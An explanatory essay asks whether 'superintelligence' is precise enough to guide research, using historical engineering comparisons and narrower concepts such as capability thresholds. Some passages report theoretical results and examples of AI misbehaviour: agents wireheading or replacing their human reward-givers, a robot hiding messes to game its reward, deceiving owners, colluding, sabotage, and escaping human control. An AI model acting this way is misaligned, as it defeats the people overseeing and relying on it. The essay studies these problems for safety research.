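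Such work might never end. Rice and Manheim (2022) collected the arguments for and against MIRI's research in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*. They call a theory precise if other people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it, and imprecise if it is more like a helpful analogy. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories always to be imprecise. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, suspects that good reasoning is messy in its details, in which case there may be no neat theory to find. Daniel Dewey, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that even a precise theory would help, since AIXI is exact but doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Engineers might also build a superintelligence before the theorists finish.

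Defenders reply that researchers don't need a finished theory, because becoming much less confused might be enough to avoid the worst mistakes. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with no way to tell whether the work is succeeding or when it should stop. Soares admitted that people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. By contrast, Cantor could show sceptics his proofs and Regnault his readings. Soares also cites James Clerk Maxwell, who condensed hundreds of pages of Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism into three lines of mathematics, but those notes came from experiments with magnets and wires.

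Yudkowsky and Soares now feel that their alignment research failed. Other people might do better, and some of MIRI's results in logic and decision theory are respectable mathematics. But deconfusion seems most likely to work where proofs or experiments can show that someone is wrong.

### Superintelligence by the same standards

Superintelligence does worst on agreed examples, because there are none. People can agree about an imaginary machine that beats everyone at everything, but they can't observe it and be surprised, and surprises such as De Luc's flask led to much of the progress in understanding temperature. The nearest real examples, such as chess programs and the gap between chimpanzees and people, are partial.

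Researchers have many partial measures of superintelligence. They can test a model on coding, persuasion or planning, and check whether it dominates people in the domains they have chosen. Regnault asked whether measures of the same kind agree, and benchmarks for current models mostly do. But that agreement may not extend to superintelligence, because people wrote those tests and can mark most of the answers. A physicist who compared mercury thermometers only between the freezing and boiling points of water would have found that they agreed well enough, and would have had no warning that they differed by 6.5 degrees at 350°C.

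Scientists have extended measurements beyond the range of a trusted instrument before. Chang's example is the electron microscope, which scientists first checked against ordinary microscopes and then used to see much smaller things. The blog post *On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties* discusses pottery kilns, which are too hot for typical thermometers, and suggests devising several ways to measure the same thing and believing the ones that agree. AI researchers could try several grading methods on work that experts can still check, then keep using the ones that agree when the work gets too hard for experts. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the graders were AI models trained on similar data, because they might make the same mistakes.

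Chang's method may also be unsuited to intelligence. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper on the method, argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardised but the meaning of quality of life can't. If the choice of domains depends on what people value, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues believe, intelligence is more like quality of life, and better instruments won't produce one agreed scale. Researchers could still use an exact definition within each project, as geneticists do.

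Unlike vital force, the concept of superintelligence can change in response to evidence. Today's models are far better at some tasks than others, which has already made it harder to talk about superhuman ability without saying at what. If successive generations of models, trained in different ways, kept improving at maths and coding but never matched people in judgement, researchers would have good reason to drop "superintelligence" as a description of what engineers are likely to build. If the models caught up in their weak areas, researchers would have something close to a first example of superintelligence. Research on existing models can help to show which is happening. But if a study's conclusions depend on how far a machine would surpass humans, researchers can't yet check them against anything.

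## How does superintelligence compare with other speculative engineering questions?

Engineers have often analysed machines that nobody could build or test at the time. Some of their conclusions held up decades later, and others remain untested. Defenders of superintelligence research often compare it with the theory of space flight, which was sound half a century before the first satellite. Critics compare it with worrying about overcrowding on Mars or fences for cloned dinosaurs.

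Four questions help compare such cases. Had anyone specified exactly what they hoped to build or prevent? Did scientists know the laws that governed it? Was there proof that it could exist? Did early work prove useful?

### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the term "exploratory engineering" for the analysis of systems that nobody can build yet but that known science appears to allow. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than predicting what people will do and when.

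Drexler's usual example is the rocket. Early in the twentieth century, engineers lacked the metalworking and other skills to build large spacecraft. But they understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength of a large aluminium structure, as Drexler explains in an extract in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). That was enough to make them confident that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit.

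Without experiments, an engineer needs another way to catch mistakes. Drexler set out strict rules for this in an appendix to *Nanosystems* (1992), which Phoenix quotes at length in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Drexler rejected any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those known to scientists. He also looked only for "lower bounds" on performance. If a bridge would stand even with the weakest plausible steel, its designer doesn't need to know exactly how strong the steel will be.

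Drexler made only modest claims for the method. According to the summary of his lecture *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (Oxford Martin School, 2013), it can answer "a limited yet illuminating range of questions". He also wrote that in an ideal world it would get only a tiny fraction of the effort that goes into pure theory, experiments or ordinary engineering. Chris Phoenix, who campaigned for Drexler's ideas, thought this too modest.

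A lower bound on what a machine can do helps show that it could be powerful. Showing that people could control it requires an upper bound, which is usually harder to find. One working design proves that a thing is possible, but a safety argument has to cover every way the machine might go wrong, including ways nobody has thought of.

### Reward-seeking agents

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard applied exploratory engineering to AI. They observed that safety engineers mostly rely on tests and mathematical proofs, both of which require a particular program to work on. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to use the mathematical structure of whole classes of future agents to predict their behavior. They admitted that this stretches Drexler's term, because the models they studied might never lead to a useful design.

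Muehlhauser and Hibbard's main model was AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest score on the Legg–Hutter measure. No computer could run AIXI, so they turned to versions that could run in principle. One rough approximation can play *Pac-Man*. Some experts doubt that anyone will reach human-level AI this way, but Muehlhauser and Hibbard replied that AIXI is still valuable as the first model of general intelligence specified fully enough to prove things about.

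Some of the proofs are about cheating. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced agent would take control of their own inputs and feed themselves rewards. Researchers call this wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains instead of eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace those people with something more reliable.

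Other proofs suggest remedies. Hibbard found that an agent can avoid wireheading if it starts with some knowledge of its environment and judges outcomes by its own model of the world, not by a reward signal. Similarly, most people avoid addictive drugs because they can foresee that addiction would change what they want in a way they now dislike. Dewey proposed agents that learn what people prefer, but designers would first have to specify what counts as evidence of a preference.

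Surprisingly, Orseau and Ring proved that if the environment can tamper with an agent's memory, a very simple agent that acts at random will sometimes beat the most intelligent agent whose actions are predictable.

These proofs weaken the complaint that research on superintelligence can't progress without a definition. They require an exact description of the agent but no agreed meaning of "superintelligence", and anyone can check them. However, a theorem about agents that maximise reward applies to a real system only if that system maximises reward. Developers use rewards to train models, but a trained model may pursue something else, and researchers have to examine the model to find out.

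Muehlhauser and Hibbard claimed only that such models reveal important problems. They cited as precedent the work of Butler Lampson, a computer scientist who used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the "confinement problem" of how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Security researchers then took up the problem. Although the work on wireheading is far from designing a rocket, it was worth doing by that standard.

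### Igniting the atmosphere

Cegłowski began his talk by recalling that, before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some physicists asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would fuse more of them and spread the reaction through the air. The physicists calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood, and he thought we understood minds far less well.

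The physicists had an exact question, because the fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. In a secret report of 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated both rates over a range of temperatures. Where they didn't know a number, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, one calculation assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the calculation gave the kind of upper bound that a safety argument needs.

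But the physics was less settled than Cegłowski implied. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists couldn't rule out ignition before the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated only that it was very unlikely. When Robert Oppenheimer discussed the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton in 1942, they concluded that they needed more experiments. Scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee made the measurements in the 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data mattered.

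Knowing the relevant physical laws doesn't prevent oversights either. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because the bomb's designers wrongly thought that one of the two kinds of lithium in it wouldn't add to the yield. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had also had to work out whether a bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about lithium instead.

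Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control*, a copy of a 2025 *Guardian* article, the physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation. He and three of his students have proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Companies can't work this out from reaction rates and temperatures, so they would have to extrapolate from contests between existing models or rely on judgement.

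The comparison supports Cegłowski less than he thought. The physicists went ahead because they could put an upper bound on the danger. If nobody can do that for superintelligence, people have less reason both to feel safe and to trust anyone who predicts disaster.

### Rockets and chess

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that governs rockets:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

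Δv is the speed a rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass with full and empty tanks. The natural logarithm, ln, grows slowly, so each extra ton of fuel adds less speed than the one before.

An engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen can reach an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. If the rocket weighs eight times as much full as empty (a mass ratio of 8), it gains 4.4 × ln 8, or about 9.1 km/s. Staying in a low orbit takes about 7.8 km/s, and a rocket loses another 1.5 to 2 km/s to gravity and air resistance on the way up, so this one would probably fall just short. With two stages, each with a mass ratio of 4, it would gain about 12.2 km/s if it dropped the first stage once empty. With an exhaust speed of only 1 km/s, a single-stage rocket would need an impractical mass ratio of about 9,000 to reach 9.1 km/s.

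Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903, and the first satellite went up in 1957. Long before engineers could build a rocket that reached space, they could use the equation to calculate how far short a design fell and what to improve. The Moon was also evidence that a body can stay in orbit, though not that people could put one there.

Computer chess took almost as long. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon pointed out that a computer could in principle play perfectly by following every possible game to its end, but no real computer could follow all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ games. Shannon suggested looking only a few moves ahead and giving each position a score, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus smaller adjustments. The machine would choose the move that led to the best score if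 its opponent also played well.

A chess computer looking three moves ahead for each side would have to examine about a billion positions. Shannon calculated that at a million positions a second, this would take more than 16 minutes per move, and the machine would still play badly. He therefore recommended examining only the promising lines of play. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using a much-improved version of the same basic method and searching about 200 million positions a second.

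Muehlhauser and Hibbard explain AIXI by comparing it to a chess computer with vast computing power, except that AIXI considers every action in every possible universe. Deep Blue's designers found ways to approximate Shannon's ideal chess computer, but today's most capable AI models came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, not from approximating AIXI. Chess also has rules that define winning, whereas AIXI's designers would have to decide what to reward.

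### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler's own subject shows that a precise target doesn't guarantee progress. *Nanosystems* describes its machines far more specifically than any definition describes superintelligence. They would build products by moving reactive molecules into place with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a whole system could assemble a kilogram of products in under three hours.

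Living cells use molecular machines to build proteins, so there was some proof that such machines can exist. But those machines are soft and work in water, and Drexler wanted stiff ones, made from materials like diamond, that would work in a vacuum.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued from 2001 that Eric Drexler's proposed molecular assemblers could never work. He thought there was no room at the site of a reaction for the ten or so atoms that the job would take (the "fat fingers" problem), and that the atoms would stick to the tool that moved them ("sticky fingers"). According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), Drexler replied that about three atoms would be enough and that researchers had already placed atoms one at a time. The two men published a final exchange in 2003 and still didn't agree.

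Both men knew what Drexler was proposing but disagreed about chemistry, so a clearer definition wouldn't have helped. Three years later the US National Academies reviewed the subject in a report quoted in A Medley of Potpourri's *K. Eric Drexler* (2018). The reviewers accepted that theorists could make calculations, but said that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

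Experiments have moved slowly. Rintamaki supports Drexler and hopes to do some of the experiments himself. He lists five milestones: moving atoms mechanically to cause a chemical reaction, building a three-dimensional structure this way, making a motor, making an assembler, and making an object large enough to see. Researchers have reached the first. In 1990 scientists at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and in 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope tip to pick up single silicon atoms and put them back. As of 2024, nobody had made the motor. The robot arm in *Nanosystems* would contain about four million atoms, and Rintamaki says even its design is not well understood.

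Phoenix argued that scientists who can't find a specific error in Drexler's work should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. That is fair to Drexler but sets too low a standard for funding, because a machine with four million atoms could fail for reasons nobody listed in advance. One commenter on the Soft Machines blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* complained that Drexler's book *Nanosystems* gives too little detail even on the diamond-based chemistry it relies on.

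Muehlhauser and Hibbard count nanotechnology as a success for exploratory engineering. Richard Feynman said in 1959 that the laws of physics would allow someone to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also credit this kind of analysis with the large American investment in nanoscale technology. But Rintamaki says that almost all of the government's money went to Smalley's kind of nanotechnology, which is chemistry at very small scales, and almost none to Drexler's machines. Scientific American's *Plenty of Room Indeed* admits that much of what is called "nano" falls short of what Feynman had in mind. Because "nanotechnology" could refer to either project, enthusiasm for one could lead to funding for the other.

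### Mars and the dinosaurs

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might one day be too crowded, but nobody had landed there yet, so he didn't know how to work on the problem productively.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. He also asked whether we would wait until 2068 to start work if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069.

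Russell is right about the spending, but he chose problems that engineers already know how to start on. A person needs a little under a kilogram of oxygen a day, so an engineer can design an air supply for Mars now. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and how hard a spacecraft would have to push to deflect it. Nobody has similar requirements for controlling a superintelligence, so Russell's reply only partly answers Ng's doubt that people can work on the problem productively.

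In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why anyone expects to clone a dinosaur soon. Newport thinks Yudkowsky made the same mistake in an interview by explaining why superintelligence would be deadly without explaining how anyone would build it. He suspects that some people spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived and then, after ChatGPT appeared, began to ask what will happen when it does.

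Newport added that the best coding models struggled to write anything beyond basic demonstrations. METR's time horizons show that this is out of date, but his question about how anyone would get from today's models to superintelligence is still a good one.

In the comments under the essay, a safety researcher whom another reader called Steven agreed with Newport that language models won't lead to superintelligence, but asked him to choose a position. If Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible, or is sure that it is more than 20 years away, he should defend that view. If it might arrive within 20 years, he argued, planning for it is ordinary prudence, since people plan that far ahead for pensions and roads, and they move a heater away from curtains without proof that it will set fire to them.

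Steven also rewrote the dinosaur example so that tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, almost all of them expected success eventually, and some founders of the field thought the animals might wipe out humanity. In that case, people certainly should give talks about electric fences.

Another commenter was less convinced by expert forecasts, because many people in the 2010s had expected self-driving cars to be common by the 2020s. The commenter accepted that the brain is purely physical but didn't think this made superintelligence feasible, since a physical brain should also make mind reading possible, and we are probably nowhere near that.

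Ng's and Newport's comparisons depend on how soon a danger might arrive and how much warning people would have, and have little to do with vagueness. A Mars colony is overpopulated if its machines can't supply enough air for everyone, and a zoo could design a *Tyrannosaurus* fence today, since palaeontologists have skeletons from which to estimate the animal's size and weight. Fence research ranks low because DNA breaks down long before it is 66 million years old, so nobody is close to cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, and because a zoo could build the fence while the hatchling was still small. A colony would likewise have decades to notice that it was filling up.

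### "The Rocket Alignment Problem"

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) defends research done before the concepts are clear. The dialogue is set in a world that has rockets but hasn't discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Most people there assume that a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the rocket at it. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, a stand-in for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that nobody knows where to point the rocket.

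Beth's colleagues are trying to work out how to fire a cannonball from a mountain so that it circles the planet forever, assuming a perfectly round planet with no air. Alfonso, a sceptic, finds this far removed from real rockets. Beth doesn't expect anyone to reach the Moon by cannon, and she knows the real planet has air. But she argues that if her colleagues can't say what the cannonball would do in the simple case, they don't understand motion well enough to send a rocket anywhere, and a more powerful engine won't help.

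This is a good answer to people who dismiss idealised models as unrealistic. It also explains why the institute's work sounds so strange. Beth's world doesn't yet have the rocket engineering terms she needs to describe it.

The dialogue is less convincing as evidence that such work will succeed. Yudkowsky and his readers know that Newton's laws exist and that Beth is looking in the right place. A similar dialogue about an alchemist studying an idealised form of mercury would sound just as reasonable to a reader who didn't know that alchemy failed. Real rocket engineers were never in Beth's position, because Newton published his laws more than two centuries before Tsiolkovsky published his equation. The person most like Beth was Newton, who did imagine a cannon on a mountain. He could check his ideas against the orbits of the Moon and the planets, while MIRI had much less to check its ideas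 against.

### Where superintelligence fits

The strongest similarity between superintelligence and the speculative technologies that succeeded is the evidence that something like it can exist. Human brains show that physical objects can have general intelligence. In Drexler's terms, the brain sets a lower bound on what matter can do. Cegłowski accepted that physical objects can be intelligent and that no physical law limits intelligence to the human level. He said that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can.

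But a brain doesn't prove that anything could greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains. Steven argues that brains work by algorithms, and that engineers who discovered these algorithms could run them faster and on a larger scale. This would produce at least a speed superintelligence, which Bostrom counts as superintelligence but Chalmers doesn't. Tegmark, quoted by MIT News, says that "there's no law of physics" against building machines more intelligent than we are. The lack of such a law is weaker evidence than a working example, since no known law of physics rules out Drexler's machines either.

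Superintelligence lacks an equation for its target. The Legg–Hutter measure is exact, but its scores depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. The closest thing AI has to the rocket equation may be the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which predict how a language model's errors in guessing the next word fall as developers increase its size, data and computing power. Tsiolkovsky knew what speed he needed, but nobody knows what error rate, if any, would make a model better than every human at strategy or persuasion, so developers can't calculate how far they have to go.

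The table includes both comparisons that critics prefer. "Target" means whatever people hoped to build or wanted to prevent.

| Case | Was the target specified? | Were the laws known? | Was there proof that it could exist? | Did early work pay off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | Mostly, but nobody had measured a key reaction | No, though stars showed that nuclei can fuse | Yes, physicists ruled out the danger |
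| Space flight | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the Moon stays in orbit | Yes, after 54 years |
| Computer chess | Yes | Yes, the rules of the game | Partly, since people play well | Yes, after 47 years |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Yes, in detail | Yes, but experts disagreed about what they allow | Partly, since cells build proteins | Very little by 2024 |
| Overpopulation on Mars | Yes | Yes | Partly, since places on Earth are overcrowded | Too early to need any |
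| Fences for cloned dinosaurs | Yes | Yes | Yes for the animal, no for the cloning | Too early to need any |
| Superintelligence | Only in clear cases | No | Partly, since human brains exist | Some exact results, of uncertain use |

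## Would narrower concepts serve research better?

Some researchers have tried to give AI safety a better-specified target than superintelligence, such as practical engineering problems, single abilities like prediction, lists of dangerous capabilities, or terms for what an AI could do to the world. People can test many of these sooner than claims about superintelligence, but they tend to leave out part of the danger the broader word covers.

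### Problems that engineers could already study

Amodei, Olah and colleagues made an early attempt at a narrower concept in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote that extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". At the time, AI's best-known successes were in games such as Go, and there was little evidence about how a highly capable agent would behave. The group preferred to study accidents, meaning harm a system causes because its designers made a mistake.

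"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems using the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none. It can't ask people about every object, so it might throw out somebody's phone. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. And habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

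Even these problems involve vague words. To train a robot to avoid side effects, someone has to say what counts as a large effect. Amodei and colleagues considered a measure called empowerment, which is, in bits, roughly how much an agent's choice of actions determines what happens next. A robot that can only press or not press a button has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. A robot has the highest possible empowerment if someone nearby writes down everything it does, though it may affect almost nothing. Because the measure was exact, two examples were enough to show that it needed work, whereas a critic can't refute Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" so quickly.

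Later writers found gaps in the list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and pointed out difficulties that existing frameworks didn't adequately cover. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger agreed that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, but noted that the 2016 paper doesn't directly discuss threats to humanity's survival. A method that stops a robot from breaking vases might fail on a machine that can deceive its owners.

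### Learning and competence

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that the standard definitions, including Good's and Bostrom's, confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, although she can't do much yet, and an expert intelligent because of what she can do, whether or not she is still learning. Drexler imagined a scientist on a drug that stops her from forming long-term memories. She might still solve a difficult problem brilliantly, and we would recognise her intelligence.

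Learning and competence usually go together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. A company can use rewards to shape a model's behaviour in training, then release a fixed copy that works without further rewards or changes. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which gives models up to 10 points in each of ten areas, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 all 10 points for maths and none for storing long-term memories.

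The distinction matters for safety because a system that has to keep learning also keeps changing, so a test it passes today may mean little next month. Engineers can test a fixed system, use it for one job and replace it. Drexler therefore wanted researchers to spend less time on a single agent that rewrites itself and more on collections of AI "services", such as translation, aircraft design and theorem proving. Each service could be superhuman at its own task. One could develop new services, so the collection could keep gaining abilities without any one machine having them all. Researchers would then study how to predict what people will approve of, how to make AI systems check one another without colluding, and how to limit the information and resources each system gets.

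Drexler admitted that such services could help criminals and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also thought automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion without a self-improving agent, so his proposal doesn't remove the problem of speed.

His claim that general-purpose agents offer "no compelling value" has not held up well. Anthropic (2026) observed that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, but can now use computers and carry out many steps of a task on their own. The distinction between learning and competence has held up better, because companies still release models in fixed versions. However, a fixed model can use new information within a task, and its developers can train the next version on what this one did. A safety test of one version may therefore be out of date within months.

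### Intelligence as prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, called Bostrom's definition "provocative but fuzzy" and tried to replace it with a task that statisticians understand. He started from Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion:

dI/dt = O / R

Intelligence (I) grows at the rate O/R, where O is the effort that goes into improving it and R is recalcitrance, or how strongly the system resists improvement. If a machine does all the work on itself, O equals I, and intelligence grows exponentially as long as R stays at 1. If improvements become harder to find, so that R also grows in proportion to I, then O/R stays constant and intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

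Nobody can say which case is realistic for "intelligence", because Bostrom gave it no units. Benthall therefore looked at prediction, which is part of many dangerous skills. A hacker has to predict what a computer will do, and a manipulator what a person will do. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

This formula gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. P(H), the prior, is how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand. Benthall considered four ways a machine might predict better. It can do the calculation more accurately, until the result is exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior without data, because it would have no grounds for choosing a better one. It can also collect better data, but that requires contact with the outside world. He concluded that a machine can't get far by rewriting its own code,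 and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

The argument is easier to check than most arguments about superintelligence, but it doesn't estimate how far existing machines are from the limits it describes, three of which are absolute and one of which is not. A program that could become a million times faster before reaching its hardware limit would have plenty of room to improve. It might also buy hardware and gather data over the internet. Benthall said that his argument wasn't decisive.

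Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, also treats intelligence as prediction but reaches a different conclusion. He accepts that prediction has limits. Weather forecasts, for example, are less reliable for more distant dates because small measurement errors grow over time. But this doesn't show that people are anywhere near the limits. He asks how much better than humans an AI could become at learning, from small amounts of data, which actions best further its goals.

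Sotala looked for an answer in research on human experts. In one case, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was hotter and quieter than it should have been, and water hardly affected it. The floor then collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. People build up such expectations through practice, but only if they find out whether they were right. Chess masters and weather forecasters get quick feedback and become real experts, while stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't.

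If machines also depend on feedback, that would help explain why the models of late 2026 have a savant profile. Bostrom's definition doesn't mention how a machine gets its abilities, so nobody could have predicted that profile from it.

But Sotala asks about learning from small amounts of data. A fixed program that learned from billions of examples would do badly by this standard, even if it was skilled at writing computer viruses. Someone who accepts Drexler's distinction would say that Sotala measures how well a system learns, while a government worried about an attack next week needs to know what the system can already do.

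### Lists of dangerous capabilities

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to watch three particular capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. They write that the term "AGI" is not very useful because machines acquire abilities unevenly. An AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, so there is no clear moment when anyone achieves AGI.

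However, they kept the word "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. This looks inconsistent. If a machine that can't fold clothes makes "AGI" unclear, it should also make "superintelligence" unclear, since that term covers virtually all tasks.

The position seems mostly consistent, for two reasons. First, as with "human level", disputes about which tasks count matter less the further ahead a machine is. Second, Hendrycks and his co-authors use the terms for different purposes. They think states are racing to build "superintelligence", and they expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain complete dominance this way. A spy reporting on such a project couldn't wait for superintelligence to appear, so would look for signs of autonomous AI research, which is on the list.

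Their wording is less consistent than their position. The abstract defines a superintelligence as vastly better than humans at nearly all *cognitive* tasks. The executive summary drops "vastly" and requires it only to surpass humans in nearly every domain. The answer that criticises "AGI" refers to virtually all tasks, which seems to include physical ones such as folding clothes. A machine without hands could meet the abstract's definition but might fail this last one.

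Later in 2025, Hendrycks and a larger group published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines the term he had criticised. It describes AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models against that standard. This answers the complaint that nobody had specified a threshold, but the score weights ten areas equally, so a model with no long-term memory could still score 90 out of 100. The group also used separate names, such as "Pandemic AI" and "Recursive AI", for systems with particular dangerous abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends that decision-makers treat AGI as a family of concepts with different strategic implications.

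AI companies already use lists like this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company plans to do when a model crosses any of four thresholds. The version in force since July defines them roughly as follows:

| Area | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them |
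| New chemical and biological weapons | The model can replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Sabotage | People rely heavily on the model, and it has enough access, independence and cunning to make a later catastrophe permanently more likely |
| Automated research | The model could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

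Anthropic uses "doubles in speed" to mean two years' progress in one. If developers normally make training nine times more effective each year, they would have to make it 81 times more effective in a year. The arithmetic is exact, but the company also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. In 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, after rating earlier models no higher than High.

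Narrow thresholds have borderline cases too. Anthropic found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but the tests didn't show that the danger was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It introduced safeguards anyway as a precaution, but thought its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

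Some thresholds also repeat the vague language they were supposed to replace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company does not say how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from existing models with narrow superhuman abilities. The post adds that when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked area with no outside evaluators. A vague threshold does more harm if the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the model has crossed it.

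### Terms for the effect on the world

Other concepts define AI by its effects rather than its abilities. The funder Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to change society radically. Critch and Krueger proposed "prepotent" AI, which would change the world at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check profits, but profits are not a reliable measure of a model's ability. A company could make a profit by selling advertising alongside a mediocre model, or fail to make one by giving away a brilliant model.

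Effect-based terms cover the consequences people care about and require no assumptions about how the machine works. Their main weakness is that the evidence comes late. Historians recognised the Industrial Revolution long after it began, and nobody can stage a real takeover to find out whether an AI is capable of one. Researchers can let a model attack a copy of a company's network, but this measures its hacking skill, and they still have to guess at the effect.

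A LessWrong writer proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is overwhelmingly more capable than all of humanity, because people had begun to use "superintelligence" for systems that are merely very good at some coding tasks. The writer thought a clumsy new name would be easier to protect than a catchy old one. A reader asked whether a calculator would now count as a superintelligence, and saw no need to give up the old word.

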